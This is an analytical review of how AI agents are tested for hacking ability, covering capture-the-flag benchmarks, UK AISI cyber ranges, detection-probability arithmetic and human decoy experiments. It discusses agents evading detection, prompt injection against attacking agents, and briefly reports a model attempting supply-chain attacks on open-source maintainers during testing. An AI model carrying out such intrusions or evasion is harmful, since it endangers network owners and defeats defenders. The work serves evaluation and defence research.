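# Deceptive and counterattacking targets in cyber capability evaluations of AI agents

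## How AI agents are tested for hacking ability

A cyber capability evaluation measures how well an AI model can break into computer systems. AI developers run these tests on new models, as do outside organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and Irregular, a company that tests models together with their developers. The tester sets up a computer or network, gives the model a goal and some hacking tools, and records how often it reaches the goal or how far it gets. Most published tests use a passive target, meaning a vulnerable system that does not monitor, deceive or respond to the attacker. People and software monitor many real networks, and some networks contain fake files or passwords planted only to catch intruders. Whether evaluations should include these defences, or even targets that act against the attacking agent, depends partly on what current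 tests measure.

### The agent and its loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an offensive agent when someone gives it tools and tells it to break into a computer system. The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, runs the model's commands on a machine, returns the output to the model and keeps a record of the attempt so far. That machine usually runs Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with many hacking tools.

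*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of hacking tasks, defines the cycle formally. At step t, the agent has a memory mₜ, which is a stretch of text. Three operations follow.

- **Act:** rₜ, aₜ = Act(mₜ). The model reads the memory and writes a response r, which contains an action a, normally a single command.
- **Execute:** sₜ, oₜ = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). The harness runs the command. This may change the state s of the environment, and it returns an observation o, the text that the command printed.
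- **Update:** mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ). The harness adds the response and the observation to the memory, and the cycle starts again.

Agents plan within their responses. Cybench required the model to accompany each command with a reflection on the last result, the status of its plan and its reasoning. The model's memory held only the original instructions and the last three exchanges. An attack that runs to thousands of commands requires more memory than that, so harnesses for longer tests condense older parts of the record when the record grows too long.

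In this notation, deception could enter through o, because the agent never sees the state s directly. Whatever the target returns goes into the agent's memory and from there into its next plan. A passive target's output may be incomplete or confusing, but nobody has arranged it to mislead.

In late 2025, most agents struggled more with this cycle than with individual commands. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes models that usually wrote correct commands but lost track of the network's layout, drifted from the goal, or failed to change course when a route turned out to be closed. These problems hurt them more as the chain of steps grew longer.

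### Capture-the-flag tasks

Capture the flag (CTF) is the simpler of the two main test formats. It is a hacking exercise in which the player must find a secret string, the flag, hidden in a vulnerable system. CTFs come from human competitions, and Cybench took its 40 tasks from four of them. Each task has a goal description, starter files and an evaluator program that compares the agent's answer with the flag. The agent works in an isolated software environment and connects over a network to any vulnerable server, which runs in a separate environment. If the agent gets a copy of the server's code, the copy can contain a dummy flag, so the agent has to attack the server to get the real one. The agent scores 1 if it finds the flag and 0 if it does not.

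All-or-nothing scoring gives little information about models that fail at nearly everything, as models did in 2024. So Zhang and colleagues also broke tasks into a series of questions, such as which file contains a password, with the flag as the last answer. They could then score a model on whether it found the flag without help, whether it found the flag after working through the questions (the guided task), and what fraction of the questions it answered correctly. In one run GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered four of five questions correctly, including the last, so it scored 4/5 on the questions and 1 on the guided task.

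Cybench measures a task's difficulty by the time the first human team needed to solve it in the original competition. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Working without guidance, the eight models tested solved no task that had taken the first team longer than 11 minutes.

The best Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular, with most of the rise in the second half of 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete every task, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), though Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks. Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also warned in this testimony to a US House subcommittee that many public cyber benchmarks were close to saturation, the point at which most models score so highly that the results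 no longer distinguish them.

A perfect Cybench score may overstate a model's hacking ability. The benchmark's makers chose recent tasks, from 2022 to 2024, so that models would not have seen them in training. That is less likely to hold for a model trained in 2026, because the tasks and solutions have been public for years. But scores have also risen on private tests. On the hardest of Irregular's private tasks, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn.

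AISI's own collection of short tasks also has little room left to measure improvement. It contains 96 tasks at four levels, the highest of which, expert, corresponds to ten or more years of professional experience. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts a year later. To compare models over time, AISI converts such results into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability.

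These horizons depend on how many tokens, or small pieces of text, an agent can read and write before it has to stop. AISI set the limit low, at 2.5 million tokens per task, to keep results comparable. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and two models released that spring beat both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, those of eight hours or more, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the limit. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

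### Cyber ranges

A CTF task tests one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives this as a reason for the institute's move to more complex tests, and adds that CTFs represent defensive monitoring poorly. The institute instead uses a cyber range, an isolated network of many machines for practising or testing attack and defence. In the range, AISI gives an agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and leaves it to work alone over many steps.

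The institute's best-known range is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network, so it does not have to get in from outside. It must explore, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and finally extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) counts 32 steps in nine milestones, which let the evaluators measure how far a failed run got. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. That is a judgement and not a timed result. The token limit for recent models is 100 million per run, forty times the limit on the short tasks, and a run of that size cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

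"Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, equipment that runs physical machinery. It has fewer steps than "The Last Ones", but models took longer to solve it.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones. Two months later, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Its other seven attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, not much further than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the part of the range that consists of ordinary office computing, so AISI cautioned against concluding that it was bad at industrial systems.

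In May the newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two equally good versions of a model would differ by three or more successes in roughly a quarter of comparisons, so the result on The Last Ones alone is weak evidence that the newer version was better. The first solutions of Cooling Tower are stronger evidence. AISI also found that the token budget probably still limited performance, even at 100 million tokens, so these figures probably underestimate what the models could do.

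The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that by the summer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed the full simulation, The Last Ones. The simulation was becoming too easy to test the strongest models, as Cybench had.

### The newest scores

AISI responded with a set of harder ranges, the hardest of which is "Zero Energy". It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, it has no weak path planted for the model to find, and its builders hardened it considerably by removing real weaknesses. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure.

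In AISI's Zero Energy cyber range, the agents started on a Kali Linux machine with a network connection but no valid account. Their goal was administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part of the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

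GPT-5.6 Sol had come close to finishing The Last Ones, so on that range it would have looked only a little weaker than the next two models. On Zero Energy it never succeeded, while those two models solved it every time. The harder range therefore revealed a gap that the easier one would have mostly hidden, but it can't measure improvement beyond those two models because they already have perfect scores.

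The range was also easier than AISI's designers had intended. They meant for agents to break into the outer machines before reaching protected internal services, but the range's router was misconfigured, so agents could reach those services directly. A Windows security feature that protects stored credentials was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. None of this explains why one model failed and two succeeded under what seem to have been similar conditions.

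Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results for the same model. One of its test suites, FrontierCyber, uses current commercial and open-source products with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, and neither model solved any in the top tier. The predictions were imperfect, since GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on "Hard" challenges but 30% on "Medium" ones. On CyScenarioBench, a suite of long, multi-stage attacks, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27%.

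Irregular's short tasks also tested evasion, the skill of getting past defences unnoticed, which bears more directly on targets that fight back. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Astra scored 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The suite has only 22 tasks in all, so I would not rely on the exact scores.

### What the ranges leave out

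AISI wrote in April that its ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, and do not penalize a model for actions that would set off security alerts. The institute concluded that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems. The results supported the narrower claim that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access.

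Zero Energy closes part of this gap. It ran automated endpoint protection, software on each machine that looks for malicious activity, so it is not strictly a passive target. But Zorz notes that it had no security operations centre, the team that watches a network for signs of attack, and no human or AI to respond to incidents. AISI has said it plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for active defenders.

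Besides hardening a target, defenders can add decoys to it. A decoy is a fake asset, such as a file, password or server, that legitimate users have no reason to touch. Anyone who does is probably an intruder, and they waste time on it. A honeypot is a whole decoy machine or service where the defender can watch what an intruder does. A canary is a decoy, often a fake credential, that raises an alarm when used. *ARCD newsletter Feb 2025* (2025), on British research into AI for cyber defence, describes the general tactic as drawing potential attackers into a controlled environment to protect the real system.

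A live defender is a person or an AI agent that watches the target and responds during the attack, for instance by cutting off a machine or cancelling a stolen password. A counterattacking target returns content meant to stop, exhaust or take over the attacking agent. It usually does this through prompt injection, which is placing text in what a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. This can work because the agent has to read the target's output to continue.

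### What the scores are for

Developers use cyber scores to decide who may use a model and under which restrictions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start Project Glasswing, an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and that Anthropic was exaggerating. Meserole describes Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as ways to give trusted defenders advanced capabilities.

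Developers also use scores to judge whether a model has reached a risk threshold, a level of capability they define in advance and tie to precautions. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the level the company calls "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating at its launch, and Constantin reports that AISI considered the Zero Energy results consistent with both ratings. OpenAI released both models despite the rating. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled, so its scores measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer can get them to do.

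An agent's behaviour during a test can matter as well as its score. In its September 2026 system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Governments use the results to judge how much time defenders have. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were 4 to 7 months behind closed models in hacking ability. It treats that gap as time for organisations to prepare. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately because of the Zero Energy results, which came from a test with no active defenders.

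## What a score against a passive target does and does not show

If an agent breaks into a passive target in 6 of 10 attempts, its score estimates how often it succeeds when nobody opposes it. Its chance of success against a defended network may be much lower. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, makes the broader point that benchmarks give "cyber-capable" a working definition but "do not estimate real-world autonomous cyber risk".

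Carelessness has almost no consequences for an agent attacking a passive target. The agent can scan every machine on the network without trying to avoid detection and try a hundred wrong passwords before the right one, and the run still counts as a full success. It can also safely trust everything it reads, because nobody has planted anything false. On a monitored network with decoys, the scan might raise an alarm, the wrong guesses might lock an account, and a planted password might waste the agent's time and reveal the intrusion. A pass-or-fail score doesn't record how often an agent takes these risks, so two agents with the same score could fare very differently against a defender.

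### A 32-step example

Small risks of detection accumulate quickly over a long attack. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps. If a defender noticed each step independently with probability d, an agent would have a (1 − d)³² chance of finishing unnoticed. That is about 52% if d is 2%, 19% if d is 5% and 3% if d is 10%. These values of d are illustrative.

A model that scores higher on a passive test can do worse on a monitored network. Suppose one model finishes 90% of its passive runs, but a defender has a 10% chance of noticing each step. Another finishes only 50%, but the defender has a 2% chance of noticing each step. If every run takes 32 steps, and detection is independent across steps and unrelated to whether the run would otherwise succeed, the first model finishes unnoticed about 3% of the time (0.9 × 0.9³²) and the second about 26% (0.5 × 0.98³²).

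Counting steps probably understates how likely a clumsy agent is to be detected. A single step can take many commands, and failed commands can raise alarms too. If a run takes 1,000 commands and the defender has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing each, the agent stays unnoticed 37% of the time. An agent that needs twice as many commands to reach the same goal stays unnoticed 14% of the time.

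The assumption of independence is harder to defend. A monitoring system that misses an agent's first ten steps may be badly configured, in which case it will probably miss the next ten as well. Suppose defenders detect nothing on half of all networks and 10% of steps on the other half. The average is 5%, but the agent's chance of finishing unnoticed on a randomly chosen network is 52%, rather than the 19% it would be if detections were independent. Variation between steps has the opposite effect. If defenders detect one step 80% of the time, and the other 31 rarely enough to keep the average at 5%, the chance falls to 9%. An average detection rate is therefore of little use without knowing how detections are distributed across networks and steps.

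There is some evidence that an alerting system can miss a whole attack. AISI set AI agents to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems with the same defences as the originals. One basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. AISI also had a more advanced monitoring system, so this finding applies to one product and not to the network's defences as a whole.

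An alarm stops an attack only if someone responds in time. Suppose the response takes four hours and each of the 32 steps takes the same amount of time. In a 16-hour attack, an alarm must come during the first 24 steps to stop the attack. If the attack takes 5 hours 20 minutes, the alarm must come during the first eight. Both durations are realistic for current models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, as Zorz reports. Its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

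| Chance of noticing each step | Agent finishes if any alarm stops it at once | Agent finishes a 16-hour attack, four-hour response | Agent finishes a 5 h 20 min attack, four-hour response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52% | 62% | 85% |
| 5% | 19% | 29% | 66% |
| 10% | 3% | 8% | 43% |

At a detection rate of 5%, the fast attack is more than three times as likely to finish as the simple formula implies. The figures would move back towards the first column if the response team answered within minutes, and the alarms would make no difference if the team responded only after the attack had finished. Experiments with decoys have begun to measure how soon alarms come.

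Speed and noise are also partly the attacker's choice. TechTarget's *AI attacks lack stealth* (2026) describes Chinese hackers who use slow, quiet AI attacks to avoid detection, although most AI attacks remain noisy. An agent that knows it must avoid a defender might give up some speed for a lower d. It has no reason to do this on a passive target, so the noise it makes there may differ from the noise it would make against a defended one.

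### How noisy successful agents are

*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tried to measure carelessness directly. It gave eight models 14 small hacking tasks, each of which an agent could solve cleanly or recklessly. The instructions did not mention stealth. A panel of three language models then read the full record of each run and voted on whether the agent had exposed itself or done needless damage.

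The agents solved the task in 68.4% of 771 runs. They solved it cleanly in 43.8% of runs and noisily in 24.5%, so more than a third of the successes were noisy. A pass-or-fail score would not have distinguished the noisy successes from the clean ones.

Dawson and Wood conclude that solving ability and stealth are largely independent, but their figures suggest that the better solvers may have been noisier. The two models with the lowest solve rates were noisy in about 15% of their successes, while the other six were noisy in 34% to 45%. A high solve rate therefore did not indicate stealth, although the difference in noise could be an effect of the tasks, since a weak model may solve only those where the obvious route happens to be quiet.

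The study had no defender, so it doesn't show how often a real one would have caught these agents. No human experts checked the panel's votes, and three of the tested models were also on the panel. The results describe the models' default behavior, and a model told to avoid detection might do much better.

### RAND's re-test

A RAND study published in June 2026 is one of the clearest calls for active defenders in evaluations. It followed an AISI-commissioned trial, which Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted a set of hacking challenges, half of them with access to AI models. Nearly everyone failed the harder attack chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among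 novices and 5 points among technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for coding agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and intervened minimally, to deal with hung processes.

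This does not show how much of the change came from better models. The re-test used newer models, but it also let them act directly instead of advising a person through a chat window. Refusals had also slowed half of the participants with AI access. And in the re-test, one model built on progress another model had already made on a target, so not every run was a fresh start. RAND treats this as a risk in its own right, since a real agent could build on an earlier intrusion that nobody had fully cleaned up.

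RAND concluded that evaluations must go beyond CTFs and passive systems to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. It also noted that testing only offence leaves out how AI helps defenders. It conceded that tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive to build, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill.

The re-test involved no defenders. It shows that these challenges had become too easy, a problem that harder passive targets could also fix. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved fewer than half of the FrontierCyber challenges, so that suite can still measure improvement. But tests against harder passive targets can't show whether a defender would have caught the agent. The main reason to add defenders is therefore the difference between opposed and unopposed success, which would matter even if no passive test were saturated.

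### The case for passive tests

One reason to keep passive tests is that many real networks have little more protection than a passive target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 announcement, that "tech on the cheap" had left UK organisations exposed to AI that finds and exploits longstanding weaknesses. RAND thinks it reasonable to assume that novices can already exploit many unpatched systems with AI agents, or will be able to very soon. For an organisation with no one monitoring its network, an agent's success without opposition is close to the right thing to measure, because a test with a skilled defender would understate the organisation's risk.

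Recent incidents support this. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. These cases are a biased sample, because attempts that a defence stopped early would be less likely to make the news. Still, they show that an agent does not always need to outwit anyone to get into a real system.

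Another argument is that a passive score can serve as a cautious upper bound. If the agent, network and token budget stay the same, adding a defence that only makes the attack harder can't improve the agent's score. An agent that almost never succeeds without opposition will almost never succeed with it, so the developer can rule out the danger without paying for a team of defenders. This is a good argument for using passive scores to screen weak models, and it suits a regulator who would rather overestimate a threat than underestimate it.

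Defended tests can be falsely reassuring in a way that passive tests are not. An agent might fail because the testers hired an unusually good defender, and that failure would be weak evidence that an organisation with an average one is safe. The agent might also fail because nobody told it that stealth mattered.

Overall risk can be high even when a low score is accurate. In the 32-step example with d at 10%, an agent that would otherwise always succeed has a 3.4% chance of finishing unnoticed. An attacker who tries 100 such networks has about a 97% chance of getting through at least one. At $168 per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for solving Zero Energy, 100 attempts would cost about $17,000. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that getting caught has no consequences for the attacker. Defenders who warn one another would lower the odds. But a criminal who doesn't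 care which company pays can tolerate a higher failure rate than a spy with one particular target.

### When the upper bound fails

An agent's best possible performance without opposition is an upper bound on its performance against a defended target. But a test measures only what the agent achieved with a certain prompt, harness and budget, which may be far less than its best. The measured score is therefore a lower bound on the agent's best performance without opposition, and a more competent attacker using the same agent could achieve a higher success rate than that score even on a defended network.

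In April, AISI described Mythos Preview as "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks. Thesis9 reports that AISI called the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". A score against a passive target can be both a floor for what the model can do and a ceiling for what it would do against opposition, but only if the testers got close to the model's best performance.

A low score may understate a model's ability if the prompt or harness was poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that third parties have reportedly used better harnesses to reveal greater hacking ability than developers found before release. StealthBench contains a more extreme example. When Dawson and Wood first ran GPT-5.6 Sol through an intermediary service, a content filter interfered and the model issued no commands in 50 of 70 runs. With approved access directly from OpenAI,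 it solved the task in 44 of 69 usable runs, so a tester who saw only the first score could have wrongly concluded that the model was incapable. Even the later runs may understate its ability, because its reasoning setting was switched off for compatibility with the harness.

A token budget can be too small in the same way, as AISI's probably was on The Last Ones. AISI also acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting. An upper-bound claim is more convincing if testers have shown that larger budgets and better prompts no longer raise the score.

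The argument also fails when a person works with the agent. The person can get the agent past an obstacle that would otherwise end the run, and the *International AI Safety Report* lists this as another way evaluations understate risk. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models in the Zero Energy test could help a human attacker.

Finally, the tested network has to be at least as easy to attack as the real one would be without its defenders. That may not hold for a small, carefully built range. Zero Energy had no cloud systems, no real users and none of the outdated software that accumulates in a real company. A larger network takes more work to explore but offers more ways in. Defences can also create ways in, since monitoring software often has extensive control over the machines it protects. An agent could therefore fail on a small passive range and still succeed on a real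 company network that has a security team.

### What a saturated test cannot distinguish

Once models score near 100%, the upper-bound argument no longer helps rule out a danger, because no model can score above 100% anyway. The passive score still indicates that the attack will probably work on an undefended network, but the success rate on a defended network could be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

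A saturated test also cannot separate strong models from stronger ones. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. At the usual 95% confidence level, these results are compatible with true success rates as low as 78% and 76% respectively, so one model could be considerably more reliable than the other without the scores showing it. AISI wrote in April that environments without defences would soon be unable to discriminate between the most capable models or reveal trends. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May it was unclear whether the latest jump in AISI's short-task results was a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

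Time and cost still distinguish models after success rates no longer do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time to solve Zero Energy was about 36% of GPT-6 Astra's, and its median cost was about 39%. That speed could be an advantage against a defender who takes hours to respond, but it would be worth less if the faster model were also easier to detect. The published success rates, times and costs don't show whether it was.

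Real-world events have not filled this gap. According to Epoch AI, sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview pointed out that the launch of the comparable GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe. As of September 2026, according to Martin, nobody had observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record rate at which software makers were issuing patches. Defences may explain part of this, but so may the patches, AI developers' safeguards, or attackers' slow adoption of the tools. The *International AI Safety Report* cautions that incident reports are rarely enough to attribute such trends to AI with confidence.

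## How decoys affect human attackers

Researchers tested decoys on people before testing them on AI agents, and most expectations about decoys come from those human experiments.

### Why touching a decoy gives an intruder away

*SoK*, a survey of honeypot research (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), notes that a single network log entry often contains too little information to distinguish an attack from normal work, so analysts have to combine evidence from many sources. A decoy avoids most of this work because legitimate users have no reason to touch it.

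Bayes' rule shows how much this helps. Let p be the chance that an intruder is on the network on a given day, h the chance that an intruder sets off the alarm that day, and f the chance that innocent activity does. The probability that an alarm means an intruder is then ph / (ph + (1 − p)f). Suppose p is 1% and h is 50%. If f is 10%, an alarm means an intruder about 5% of the time. If f is 0.1%, it means an intruder about 83% of the time. So a decoy can be a strong signal even if it misses half of all intruders, as long as innocent people almost never touch it. Some false alarms still occur in practice, because curious employees open files and an organisation's own scanning software contacts every machine.

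Besides detecting attackers, a decoy can delay them, divert them from a real weakness they would otherwise have found, and make them doubt their tools, their skills or what they see. These effects can occur separately. A fake password that fails at once delays the attacker by only a few seconds but can still raise an alarm. A fake server that nobody monitors can waste a day of an attacker's time without revealing them. An attacker who patiently checks everything is delayed but not diverted. A warning about a decoy could be enough to cause doubt, even if no decoy exists.

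Decoys are a form of active defence, in which defenders engage intruders inside their own network instead of only trying to keep them out. Defenders have used honeypots since at least the 1980s, according to Bridges and colleagues. In 2013 the cryptographers Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest proposed honeywords, false passwords stored next to each user's real one, so that a thief who steals the list and tries a false one raises an alarm. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, later published Engage, a framework that helps defenders plan this kind of defence. For a long time, few controlled experiments tested whether these methods worked against skilled human attackers.

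### The Tularosa study

The best-known experiments come from a group led by Kimberly Ferguson-Walter of the US National Security Agency. The group began with a three-person red team, professionals who look for weaknesses in networks by attacking them with the owner's permission. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) reports that decoys made up 19% of the machines on one part of a live network but drew 83% of the team's exploits, or attacks on specific flaws. On average, each decoy drew about 21 times as many exploits as each real computer. The attackers blamed their failures on typing errors and unreliable tools.

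In a later round, the researchers removed all the decoys but still warned the team about them. The team spent a lot of time searching, confidently labelled real machines as fake and never concluded that there were no decoys. In the last round, the team received the decoy product's manual. It then avoided raising alarms, but only by going back to slower, older methods. The same three people took part in every round and there was no control condition, so learning could explain some of these changes.

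*The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes a much larger follow-up in which more than 130 professional red-teamers each attacked an identical copy of a simulated company network with 50 real computers. Some participants also faced 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines did but on which every exploit failed. Separately, the researchers told some participants that there might be deception on the network, which produced four groups: decoys and a warning, decoys only, a warning only, and neither (the control group).

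Participants worked alone for a day under each set of conditions, and the main results come from the first day. The researchers told them to gather as much information as possible without endangering future operations. The researchers left out CTF-style flags because they thought flags would distort people's behaviour, but this made success harder to score.

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed 123 of the participants. The table combines its figures with counts from Ferguson-Walter's doctoral thesis, *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense* (2020). Participants used EternalBlue, a Windows exploit, more than any other exploit, and it worked on several of the real machines.

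| First-day result | Control | Warning only | Decoys only | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| People detected launching EternalBlue at a real machine | 17 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| People who saw an EternalBlue success message | 14 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| EternalBlue failure messages, whole group | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3,015 | 1,098 |
| Exploit successes reported per person | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
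| People who copied valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Decoys reduced attackers' progress on most measures. Participants aimed an average of 23 commands at real machines when decoys were present and 32 without them. In the control group, 53% tried to use a stolen administrator account, compared with 25% of those who had both decoys and a warning. (The 2021 paper reports a p-value of .0034 for this difference, but its test statistic implies about .034.) Thirteen of 63 people without decoys copied valuable files, compared with 6 of 60 with them, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

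The evidence that decoys kept people out altogether is weaker. About 34% of participants without decoys saw at least one EternalBlue success message, compared with 29% of those with decoys. Ferguson-Walter's 2022 article reports a 65% decrease in EternalBlue successes, but the counts in the earlier paper imply a decrease of about 35% per person, to 65% of the rate without decoys. I think the reported 65% decrease is a mistake.

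#### Detection and delay

Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine. A single packet of network traffic triggered the alarm, so a routine network scan, which sends packets to every machine, was enough to set it off. An alarm that required an attempt to log in to a decoy would have caught only 33 of the 60 people.

The first alarm came after an average of 21 minutes in the group that had only decoys and 12 minutes in the group that was also warned. Participants first aimed their main attack tool at a specific real machine after an average of 129 minutes if they had not been warned and 175 minutes if they had. A defender who responded within an hour of the alarm would often have been in time to prevent that first attack. The four-hour response in the 32-step example would often have been too late to prevent it, but could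 still have limited what followed.

The decoys-only group had 3,015 failure messages, nearly three times as many as any other group, which is the clearest sign of delay. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that people with no reason to suspect deception kept retrying exploits that could not work. However, the difference between groups was not statistically significant, and a few very persistent people could have produced much of it.

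#### Diversion or just more machines?

When decoys were present, 52% of the commands that included a machine's address were directed at a decoy. Choosing targets at random would have given almost the same result, because half of the machines were decoys. The decoys in the pilot attracted far more than their share of attacks, but those in the main study seem to have protected real machines mostly by outnumbering the places where an attack could succeed.

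Adding 50 real but well-secured computers might have slowed the attackers about as much, but the study didn't test this. Ferguson-Walter acknowledges that the extra machines made the task longer and harder, and argues that this is part of how decoys work. That is a fair answer for a company deciding whether to buy decoys, but it doesn't establish whether the attackers made worse decisions because they were deceived.

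#### Doubt

The warning-only group's progress did not differ significantly from the control group's, possibly because the warning did little to change people's beliefs about whether deception was present. On a scale from 1 (definitely no deception) to 5 (definitely deception), average belief was 3.60 with decoys and 2.19 without. It was 3.21 with a warning and 2.58 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

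Some participants blamed deception that wasn't there. One member of the warning-only group reported spending most of the day "going down rabbit holes that led me nowhere". Another participant, who had both decoys and a warning, was the only one to identify any decoys correctly, but also mistook several real machines for fakes. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that participants who believed in deception were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt and to become frustrated. The causation could run either way, since someone who is struggling has more reason to suspect a trick.

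Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys combined with a warning had the greatest effect, contrary to the common view that deception must stay secret to work. I find the evidence mixed. Among people who faced decoys, those who were warned targeted twice as many decoys with their main attack tool and set off the first alarm sooner. But only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of those who weren't warned. The researchers interpret this as slower progress, but greater caution would explain it equally well. The safer conclusion is that a vague warning did not make the decoys useless.

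The 2021 paper also tested many outcomes and, for lack of space, left out comparisons that were not significant. Several of the published p-values lie between .01 and .05, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Nearly all the measures point the same way, which is more persuasive, although they overlap heavily.

A second controlled experiment supports the broad result. In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues put the deception on the computers themselves and gave participants one specific data-theft task. Deception prevented some people from completing the task and increased confusion and surprise. Ferguson-Walter reports that even those who finished took significantly longer. No participants received a warning, so the study provides no evidence about the effect of warnings.

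### Honeyquest

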